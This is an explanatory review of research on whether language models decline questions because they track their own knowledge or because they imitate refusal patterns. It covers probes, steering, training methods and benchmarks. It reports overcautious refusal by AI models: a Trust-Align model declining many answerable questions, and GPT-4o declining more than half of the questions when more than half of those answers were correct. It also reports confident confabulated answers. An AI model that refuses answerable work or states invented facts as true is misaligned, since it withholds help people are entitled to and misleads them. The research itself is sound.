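# How to tell whether a language model refuses because it knows what it does not know or because it imitates refusals

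## Two explanations for a model that says it does not know

Chat assistants run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue a piece of text. When someone asks for a fact, an assistant may answer correctly, decline to answer, or give a false answer in the same assured tone as a correct one, which researchers call a hallucination or a confabulation. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention (declining to answer) by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three grounds for declining: the question is flawed, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. A refusal on the ground of not knowing is an ignorance refusal.

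Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan. No famous person is named Michael Batkin, and when asked what sport he plays, the model replies that it does not have enough information.

That reply could come from self-knowledge, meaning an internal signal that depends on whether this particular model has the fact, and that the model uses when it declines. It could also be refusal mimicry. Developers often train a model to refuse by replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know" and training it on the result. This teaches the model to rely on any feature of a question that predicts an "I don't know" answer. An unremarkable name plus a request for a biographical detail might be enough. A mimic would decline the Batkin question even if Batkin's biography had appeared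 a thousand times in its training data, and it would invent an answer to a question that looked easy. Nobody can tell from this one reply which explanation is correct.

Both explanations have some support. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named entity. They showed that these signals affect refusals and suggested that models might have self-knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a language model for classical Chinese, gives more support to imitation. The model's internal numbers showed signs of uncertainty, but it had learned its phrases of uncertainty as surface patterns unconnected to those signs. That result concerns what a model learns from text alone, and the paper allows that later training on human feedback can build the connection,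 so the question remains open for chat assistants. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what models can tell about their own processing, describes the findings on awareness of knowledge limits as mixed.

### How a question becomes an answer

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for the word "play" come to reflect which person the question is about. A second component, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately, and researchers often think of it as where the model looks up stored facts. Each component adds its output to the list already there, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate,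 Steer, and Improve*, their survey of methods for studying the insides of models.

A hidden state is the list of numbers at a given layer and word position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) closely examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 would become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

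A refusal begins as a high probability for an opening word such as "I". Before the model produces anything, its hidden states must already contain whatever makes that word likely, which is why Kazei and many others take their readings at the last position of the question. The state there summarises the question and carries information about the coming reply, but the model has not yet written any words that could affect the reading.

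A model's token probabilities are the easiest evidence to get about what it knows, since a model that has a fact should put most of its probability on the right answer. But a token's probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so it can be low either because the model lacks the fact or because there are several good ways to begin the sentence.

Such a confidence score can be judged by its calibration and its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A well-calibrated model that gives 200 answers at 70% confidence should get about 140 of them right. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. Liu and colleagues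 treat the two abilities separately, and a model can easily have one without the other. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence on everything has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. If the same model reported 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, it would have terrible calibration but an AUROC of 1.0, and a developer could build an excellent refusal rule by setting the threshold between the two numbers.

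### Reading and changing hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To fit one, a researcher records the hidden states for many questions whose outcome is known, such as "answered correctly" or "answered wrongly", and fits one weight for each number in the state. The probe makes its prediction by comparing the weighted sum with a threshold, and the researcher tests it on questions left out of the fitting.

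A probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues stress that a hidden state may contain information that the model doesn't use, so an accurate probe is weak evidence of what causes the model's behaviour. The hidden state also encodes the question, so a probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly may instead be detecting the topic. Kazei controls for this by training other classifiers only on features of the question, such as its year, subject area, length and keywords, and counting only the accuracy that the probe adds beyond the best of them.

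Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and observing the effect. They can set a component to zero or to its average value (ablation), or replace its value with the one from a run on a different question (patching). They can also steer the model by changing its hidden state *h* to *h* + *a*·*v* while it runs, where *v* is a chosen direction and the number *a* sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by taking the average hidden state over one group of questions, such as those the model refuses, and subtracting the average over another group, such as those it answers.

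If the model refuses more when *a* goes up, the direction can cause refusals. It is less certain that the direction causes them on ordinary questions, because a large enough *a* may put the model into a state that no real question would produce. Zhang and colleagues list such side effects as a weakness of steering, along with the risk that one direction mixes several concepts.

Researchers usually think that a single number in a hidden state helps represent many unrelated things, and they use sparse autoencoders to try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates the hidden state as a sum of features from a dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. A training penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, such as "unknown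 person". They can also use the feature to steer the model. But the name is an interpretation, and the reconstruction is never exact, so part of what the model computes may be missing from the dictionary.

### Text cue, familiar name, retrieved fact

In the Batkin case, researchers would use these tools to find which of three possible triggers the refusal responds to. Whether the refusal reflects mimicry or self-knowledge depends on the trigger.

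The simplest explanation is a cue in the question's text. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates question-side information, which different models can share, from model-side information, which is specific to a model, such as whether it has the relevant knowledge. Topic is a question-side cue. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, anyone who can tell a history question from a science question can predict many of its errors. The question's form is another cue, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

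Dates can also cue refusals. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, many of them about events after the model's training data ended. The model gave 156 wrong answers on the older material and never refused. All 147 of its refusals came on the recent material, where nearly every question names a year. The recent date cannot be the whole explanation, because the model answered 341 other questions from the same period. But the lack of refusals on the older material suggests that the model was not relying on a general check of its knowledge.

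Some benchmarks contain only text cues. Seo and colleagues make this objection to SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, because it labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, regardless of what the model has learned about mountains. Sorting such questions takes reading comprehension. The natural control is to test whether a signal fits the model it came from better than it fits other models. Plausible-looking self-reports can fail this test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about themselves described other models about as well as they described the models that made them.

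The next signal is familiarity with the name. A model trained on thousands of documents that mention "Michael Jordan" computes something different at that name than at "Michael Batkin" because of its training. This is a model-side signal, meaning information in the internal state that depends on what the model has learned. However, it does not show whether the model knows any particular fact about the person. People can similarly recognise a face without being able to say where they have seen it.

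*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that models can recognize famous names almost perfectly and still be unreliable on the facts about those people. The experiment covered four Polish models of the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Each model had to say in one sentence who someone was, for 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 with invented names. A linear probe told the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model, while counting the tokens in the name, which uses only the text, gave 0.61 to 0.68. From smallest to largest, the models described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The small models typically identified the athlete and then added an invented achievement. The marking was strict and also failed some answers that a length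 limit had cut short. A more lenient scheme gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.

Brzezinka also counted only two refusals in 2,520 answers, both from the largest model, although two thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented athletes. A signal that a probe can read almost without error had almost no effect on whether the models refused.

The familiarity signal also did well in a transfer test, which checks whether a signal or behaviour learned on one kind of question holds on another without retraining. A probe fitted on one category (athletes, cities, writers or musicians) usually worked on the others. The large drops involved cities, where the prompt had to ask "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka re-ran the test on cities and writers with the same neutral wording for both, transfer to cities rose to between 0.999 and 1.000, so the drop had come from the wording of the question.

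Even recent large models can treat invented names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. The more important mismatch for refusal occurs when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. Anthropic describes such cases in Claude, where recognising the name could be enough to switch off the refusal, and the model made something up.

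The remaining candidate is that the refusal depends on the result of an attempt to retrieve the fact itself, in this case the sport that Michael Batkin plays. Only this mechanism would respond differently to two questions about the same person when the model has the answer to just one of them.

The middle case falls between self-knowledge and mimicry. A model that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar is responding to how much it has learned about the person, not copying refusals of similar-looking questions. It would answer the same question if its training had included more about that person. But it doesn't check whether it knows the particular fact being asked for. It resembles someone who has never followed cricket and declines all questions about it. Their belief that they don't know cricket is true and useful, but they will still decline the one cricket question they happen to be able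 to answer.

Seo and colleagues' two-way split counts familiarity as a model-side signal, so evidence that a signal is model-side does not show that the model has checked for the fact. Models also train on much the same public text, so a name that is well known to one model is usually well known to others. In *When the Text Is Silent*, all three models tested recognised nearly all of the public figures. An outsider can therefore guess much of what is familiar to a given model, and comparing two models will not always separate familiarity from a text cue.

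### A thousand invented questions

An ordinary score can completely hide the difference, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, half about famous names and half about rare ones, and a model knows most of the facts about the famous names and few about the rare ones. A decision is right if the model answers when it has the fact or refuses when it does not. One model refuses every question about a rare name and answers everything else. Another checks its own knowledge, and the check is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of question.

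| Kind of question | Number | Right decisions, refusing every rare name | Right decisions, checking with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, known fact | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Famous name, unknown fact | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Rare name, known fact | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Rare name, unknown fact | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both models score 90% on the full set of 1,000 questions. In 100 of these, the name is famous but the model doesn't know the answer, or the name is obscure but the model does. On those 100, the model that judges by names scores 0% and the model that checks its knowledge scores 90%. On the other 900, the name-based model scores 100%, compared with 90% for the model that checks. A benchmark builder who discarded the 100 questions as noise would therefore wrongly rank the name-based model first.

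AUROC on the full set does not distinguish the two models. Both reach 0.90 when an answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and ties count as half. On the 100 mismatched questions, the name rule falls to 0.0 because the model knows every fact about a rare name and lacks every fact about a famous one.

Restricting the test to famous names helps, but only if we measure AUROC rather than the share of correct decisions. The name rule answers all 500 of those questions and makes the correct decision on 450, which is still 90%. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 because it treats all 500 alike, while the checking model's AUROC stays at 0.90.

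The two small rows are hard to fill in practice because whether a fact is known differs from model to model. Before deciding which refusals were mistakes, a researcher has to establish which facts are known to the model under test, for instance by asking the same question many times. Even a well-filled table cannot show whether the name rule depends on familiarity or on the look of the name. To test that, the researcher needs names that look alike but differ in how often they appeared in the model's training data.

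### Four questions for every experiment

Any experiment on ignorance refusals can be held against the same four questions.

1. Does the signal depend on what this model knows? Comparisons bear on this, with a classifier that sees only the question or with a different model, and so do experiments that add or remove a fact and leave the question as it was.
2. Is it specific to the fact? The evidence comes from mismatched questions, such as an unknown fact about a famous person, or several questions about one person of which the model can answer only some.
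3. Does the refusal depend on it? Steering, ablation and patching address this directly, whereas output probabilities and linear probes on their own show only that the signal and the refusal go together.
4. Does it hold on new kinds of questions? Transfer tests answer this, provided that the new questions do not share the topic, format or wording that went with refusals in training.

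## Training models to refuse, and testing them on new kinds of questions

A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance can grade its answers to a set of questions, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to express doubt on the questions it got wrong. Because the grades depend on what this particular model knows, the training may teach it to recognize what it doesn't know, but it may only teach it to doubt questions that look hard. Researchers can check this with a transfer test, which uses questions that look nothing like the training ones. A model that has learned to refuse based on what it knows should also refuse sensibly on these. Researchers have run such tests since 2022, with conflicting results.

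### Predicting "I know" before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know". The models made this estimate from the question alone, before proposing any answer.

For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data, so the best prediction for that question was a two-thirds probability of "I know". They added a small output to the model that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability, and trained the whole model, including this output, on these labels.

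This worked well on new trivia questions, where the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and very good calibration. On other tasks, the trivia-trained version had an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic, but only 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for school maths problems and 0.606 for LAMBADA, where the model has to complete a passage from a story. Even the arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because some sums are obviously harder than others.

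Calibration generalized worse than ranking. On LAMBADA the model gave low probabilities to almost every passage, including those it could complete. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better) was 0.431, while a model that always predicted 50% would have scored 0.25. Training on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python as well as trivia fixed most of the miscalibration. This could be because the model had to learn separately for each task what failure looks like, or because a real self-knowledge signal needed rescaling for each task.

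P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, can respond to whether an answer is available, which counts against its being a fixed judgement of a question's difficulty. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. Because the answer was in the prompt, this result provides little evidence about the model's access to its memory.

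P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. There were 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on its own questions and 40.8% on B's. Model B's was 47.7% on its own and 40.9% on A's. If P(IK) reflected only difficulty common to both models, both would have had a higher average on the same set, so a small part of the score, about six points, is specific to the model.

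Even those six points could come from differences in the topics each model knows well. If B's training text covered films unusually well, a classifier trained on B's marks could learn that B tends to get film questions right, without using any information from inside B. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each network to predict both its own marks and the other network's. For B's marks, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's marks, both starting points gave 0.863. On average, a network had an advantage of about 0.013 when predicting its own marks. Averaging the two results cancels out any advantage B has from being a better learner overall. This is some evidence of a model-side signal, but most of what P(IK) learned was available to the other model too.

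### R-Tuning

P(IK) is a number separate from the answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to express doubt in words. Their method has four steps.

1. The model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" pile and the rest into an "uncertain" pile.
2. The researchers rewrite the examples. Each one keeps its question and the correct answer, and then continues: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Examples from the certain pile end with "I am sure", and examples from the uncertain pile end with "I am unsure".
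3. They fine-tune the model on the result for one pass, scoring it only on the answer and the closing statement.
4. In use, the model answers, receives the same follow-up question, and completes the words "I am". If it continues with "unsure", that serves as the refusal.

The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no good answer. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, NEC asks about invented concepts, and SelfAware includes questions that nobody can answer. The R-Tuning version of LLaMA-7B refused 96.6% of the questions in FalseQA, 99.2% in NEC and 95.5% in the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning refused 18%, 21% and 35%, and the original model refused 9%, 2% and 17%, although both of these models were given the option to decline in the prompt.

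These very large differences don't distinguish self-knowledge from mimicry, because a program that replies "I am unsure" to everything would score 100% on all three sets. Such a program would fail on SelfAware's answerable questions, but the 95.5% figure doesn't include them.

SelfAware also has a deeper problem, which Seo and colleagues pointed out. Its labels are the same for every model, so a refusal doesn't show which facts the model has. FalseQA has the same weakness wherever common sense is enough to expose the false premise. NEC is a little better, because a model needs some familiarity with real concepts to spot an invented one, but it can do this by recognizing names, without checking whether it knows a particular fact.

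In one study, larger models refused fewer of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 refused 82.3% of them with 3 billion parameters, 71.2% with 7 billion and 62.7% with 32 billion. On another collection of unanswerable questions, the smallest model refused only 9.4% and the largest refused 56.9%, so the SelfAware rates alone do not show that the smallest model understands its limits best.

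There is also direct evidence that R-Tuning's training labels partly follow general difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave both piles of questions to GPT-3.5, a different model, and measured how much its answers varied between attempts. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-3.5 was less consistent on the questions the smaller model had got wrong. They concluded that the uncertain pile is intrinsically harder. A model can therefore learn to say "unsure" to many of the right questions by recognising which ones are generally hard.

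### Does R-Tuning carry over?

Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that generalises across tasks. Their best evidence came from models trained with R-Tuning on a mixture of five datasets, which scored higher than ordinarily fine-tuned models on a sixth, HaluEval. When they trained on half the topics of a single dataset and tested on the other half, R-Tuning scored higher in four of six comparisons and lower in two. Their measure, average precision, is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. It also rises when a model gets more answers right, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with refusal.

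An, Lou and colleagues (2026) later retested R-Tuning in *Purging the Gray Zone*, with less favourable results. They fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions (real search queries), SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions collected to be hard for GPT-4). They used the blunter form of R-Tuning, which replaces wrong answers with "I don't know". Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of how well a model still answers questions it originally knew and how well it declines those it did not. GeoDe, in the last column, is their own method.

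| Model and questions | Prompt that allows declining | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
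| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

On TriviaQA, R-Tuning beat the plain prompt by 12 to 26 points. On the unfamiliar question sets, its advantage was under two points in five of six cases, and negative in one of those. The exception was Llama3-8B on SciQ, where the prompted model almost never declined to answer. The low scores on SimpleQA are harder to interpret because a model of this size knows few of the answers, and having so few known questions lowers the half of the score that concerns them, however good the refusals are.

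GeoDe tries to train on the model's internal belief instead of on whether its answers were marked correct. An and colleagues argue that these marks are noisy, because a model sometimes guesses correctly or is marked wrong over formatting. They fit a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from the hidden state whether the model will be right. For each remaining question, they compute the distance between its hidden state **x** and the boundary where the probe's prediction switches from right to wrong, |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖, where **w** holds the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. They keep only the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary, and teach the model to answer those the probe predicts it will get right and decline the others.

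This improved on R-Tuning in all eight rows, by about five points for Llama3-8B outside trivia and by between half a point and three points for Qwen3-8B. But cleaner labels don't necessarily give a model more self-knowledge. A probe can detect a question's topic instead of the model's knowledge, so the questions on which it is most confident may be the ones whose difficulty is easiest to judge from the text.

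### Rewarding refusals on defective questions

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 differently, starting from the smallest of the Qwen2.5 models above. After some fine-tuning on examples, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One of their unanswerable problems asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*.

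On an answerable question, the model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it scores 0.3 for "I don't know", another 0.7 if it also correctly explains what is missing, and 0 for any other reply. Correct formatting adds a point in either case.

When the model can't solve a solvable problem, this scoring gives an honest "I don't know" −1 and a wild guess 0. The training therefore discourages refusing out of ignorance and encourages spotting defective questions. Abstain-R1 became much better at spotting them. Its refusal rate on the unanswerable part of the researchers' own test rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while wrongful refusals on the answerable part went from 18.8% to 20.4%. It also gained about ten points on two benchmarks absent from its training, including a rise from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. The skill is useful and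 transfers somewhat, but the labels did not depend on what the model knew.

The same experiments show that a developer can easily change a model's refusal rate. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for refusing answerable questions, refusals on unanswerable ones rose to 82.4% and wrongful refusals rose to 36.2%.

### DeclineCraft

To test whether abstention training improves a model's judgement or only its willingness to decline, a benchmark needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and they should look alike. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built such a benchmark from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. It has 700 questions that wiki pages from before April 2025 can answer, and 300 about things whose pages appeared later, such as the protection that copper horse armor gives. The same pipeline generated both sets. In the main comparison, a search program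 first gives the model five passages from the pre-April 2025 wiki, and the model may use these or its own memory.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 general models, many of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain: Abstain-R1 and two sizes of Trust-Align, which is trained to answer from supplied documents and decline otherwise. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% in the base model to 89.3% in the smaller Trust-Align model, but the Trust-Align model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Every general model attempted at least 78.7%.

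On a plot of correct abstention against questions attempted, the frontier marks the highest rate of correct abstention that any general model achieved for a given share of questions attempted. Abstention training moved all three models along this frontier but not beyond it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off and no abstention training, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% correct abstention while attempting more of the answerable questions (78.7% against 73.1%).

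The details give little support to the idea that these refusals track knowledge closely. The smaller Trust-Align model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its parent model scored 43.2% on those 395 and 49.1% on all 700, which implies about 57% on the 305 that Trust-Align attempted. So Trust-Align tended to decline harder questions, but it also declined many that its parent could answer. On the 305 it attempted, it scored 52.2%, no better than its parent. Missing documents can't explain much of this, because the search had supplied the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

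Much of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt template. When Thakur and colleagues gave that template to the untrained parent model, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, which is 40 of the 52 percentage points between the parent and Abstain-R1.

Both methods did poorly, but neither was designed for this task. Abstain-R1's training included no supplied passages, and Trust-Align's did not teach the model to draw on its own memory. The comparison is a reasonable test of transfer, though it would be an unfair test of how well the methods do what they were designed for.

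### The Refusal Index

Refusal rates mix up how readily a model refuses with whether it picks the right questions to refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed the Refusal Index to measure only the second. The index is the Spearman correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong, so it compares only their rank orders. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

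Measuring those probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first pass, the model may refuse. In the second, they ask it the refused questions again and tell it that it must answer. Every question then falls into one of four groups, based on whether the model refused it in the first pass and whether its answer was right.

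To estimate a correlation from the four counts, the method treats each question as having two hidden scores, a tendency to be refused and a difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes one threshold and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates set the thresholds, and a numerical search finds the ρ that makes the four counts most likely. The index is (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2).

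Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. If refusals were unrelated to errors, the model would get about 250 of the refused questions wrong. If the number is 350, ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57.

These are the results for 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
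| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 43% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 68% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4% | 71% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6% | 79% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13% | 31% | 0.27 |
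| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 16% | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

The figure of 0.25 for Gemma is unreliable because it falls outside the paper's own 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19. Across the 16 models, the share of correct answers explains only about a quarter of the variation in the index. A model's developer is a better predictor of its index than its size or accuracy. The index also stays fairly steady when prompts make a model refuse more or less often, unlike the usual combined scores.

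The index measures something real about a model's refusals, but it doesn't show what triggers them. In the earlier example, where 350 questions were both refused and wrong, half the questions might ask for an obscure date or a minor official, and the model might get 70% of those wrong and 30% of the others. A rule of refusing every obscure-looking question and no others would then produce exactly the same counts without using the model's knowledge. Its index of 0.57 would be higher than that of any model in the table. The index would also stay steady across prompts, as long as the prompts changed how many obscure-looking questions the model refused and not which questions looked obscure. On the thousand invented questions about famous and rare names, a model that refuses every rare name and a model that checks its knowledge would both score 0.95.

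### What a decisive transfer test must hold constant

Transfer to a new dataset is evidence against mimicry only if the cues from training stop working there, and they usually keep working. Obscure subjects are hard in trivia, search queries and science exams, so a model that refuses when a subject is obscure will transfer quite well between them. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a model may have a sound internal signal but misjudge where to set the threshold on unfamiliar material. The Refusal Index avoids the threshold problem, but it still drops when the format changes. For five open models, it averaged 0.48 on questions written from Wikipedia. It averaged 0.24 when Pan and colleagues mixed in questions with a supplied text that contradicted itself, and 0.32 when they mixed in questions with a text that lacked the answer.

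A better test would match the known and unknown questions on everything a reader can see: topic, format, wording, date and how famous the subject is. Thakur and colleagues checked part of this by training a simple word-counting classifier to tell their answerable questions from their unanswerable ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 with the names of game items left in and 0.57, close to guessing, with them removed, so it could tell the questions apart mostly by the names and only slightly by the phrasing.

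Researchers have to use the same prompt before and after training, or they may mistake an effect of the prompt template for an effect of fine-tuning. They also have to keep the proportion of unknown facts the same, since many scores shift with it. After fine-tuning, they need to test again which facts the model knows, because the training itself can change what the model gets right.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by using two models with different training text. The researcher would use trivia questions to train both models to refuse, then give both the same science questions, which should look equally hard and be answerable by only one of the two. If refusals depend on how hard a question looks, the models will decline the same questions. If they depend on whether the model knows the answer, each model will tend to decline the questions that only the other can answer.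 Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar two-model experiment, but they measured a score instead of refusals and tested the models on the same kind of trivia they had trained on.

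## Whether GPT-4o and Gemma 3 abstain when their own confidence is low

Transfer tests infer the likely reason for a model's refusals from which questions it refuses. Researchers can also measure a model's confidence before it has the option to refuse, check whether that confidence predicts its refusals, and then change the confidence to see whether the refusals change too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using models with no special training in abstention. They ran most of the analysis on GPT-4o, repeated it on Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B, and did the steering in Gemma 3.

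### The same questions with and without a way out

In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were the right answer (Sugeno), a similar wrong answer (Kazuo Tanaka), a less similar one (Linus Pauling) and an unrelated one (Golden Gate). Each model had to reply with a single number from 1 to 4, and the researchers used the probability of that number as the model's confidence.

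The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the scores by a constant before applying softmax. They chose the constant that gave the best calibration on 1,000 other questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. If two options scored 2 and 0, dividing by 4.1 would change their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 62% and 38%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. The paper gives two AUROCs for how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, 0.90 in the main text and 0.75 in a supplementary table. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) later reported 0.74 on 2,000 questions, so the lower figure is probably right.

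In Phase 2, the researchers asked the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. They instructed it to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct, and to prefer safety. They predicted these choices from the confidence measured in Phase 1, before abstaining was an option. In Phase 2, the probabilities of answering and abstaining add up to 100%, so confidence in the answers would automatically be lower when abstention was more likely.

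| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Correct when it chose to answer | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma 3 and Qwen. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

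GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose by only five points. About 60% of its Phase 1 answers to the questions it declined were correct, so its decisions to decline were a poor guide to which answers it would get wrong.

To find out whether it was responding to confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which can be written like this:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *C*)))

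Here *C* is the Phase 1 confidence, *T* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and *k* sets how sharply abstention falls as confidence rises. With confidence as the only predictor, *k* was 4.87 for GPT-4o, and the paper reports a *T* of 77%. With these values, abstention falls very gradually as confidence rises. At a confidence of 0.57, *k*(*T* − *C*) is 4.87 × 0.20 = 0.97, so the model is about 73% likely to abstain. At a confidence of 0.97, it is −0.97, and the model is still about 27% likely to abstain.

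The threshold *T* is uncertain. The 77% estimate comes from a fit that also includes question difficulty. The fit with confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746, which puts *T* at 2.746/4.871, or 56%, and the two probabilities at 49% and 12%. Difficulty had too little effect to explain the 21-point gap. The slope is more reliable because it hardly changes between the published fits.

### Difficulty, retrievability and the wording of the question

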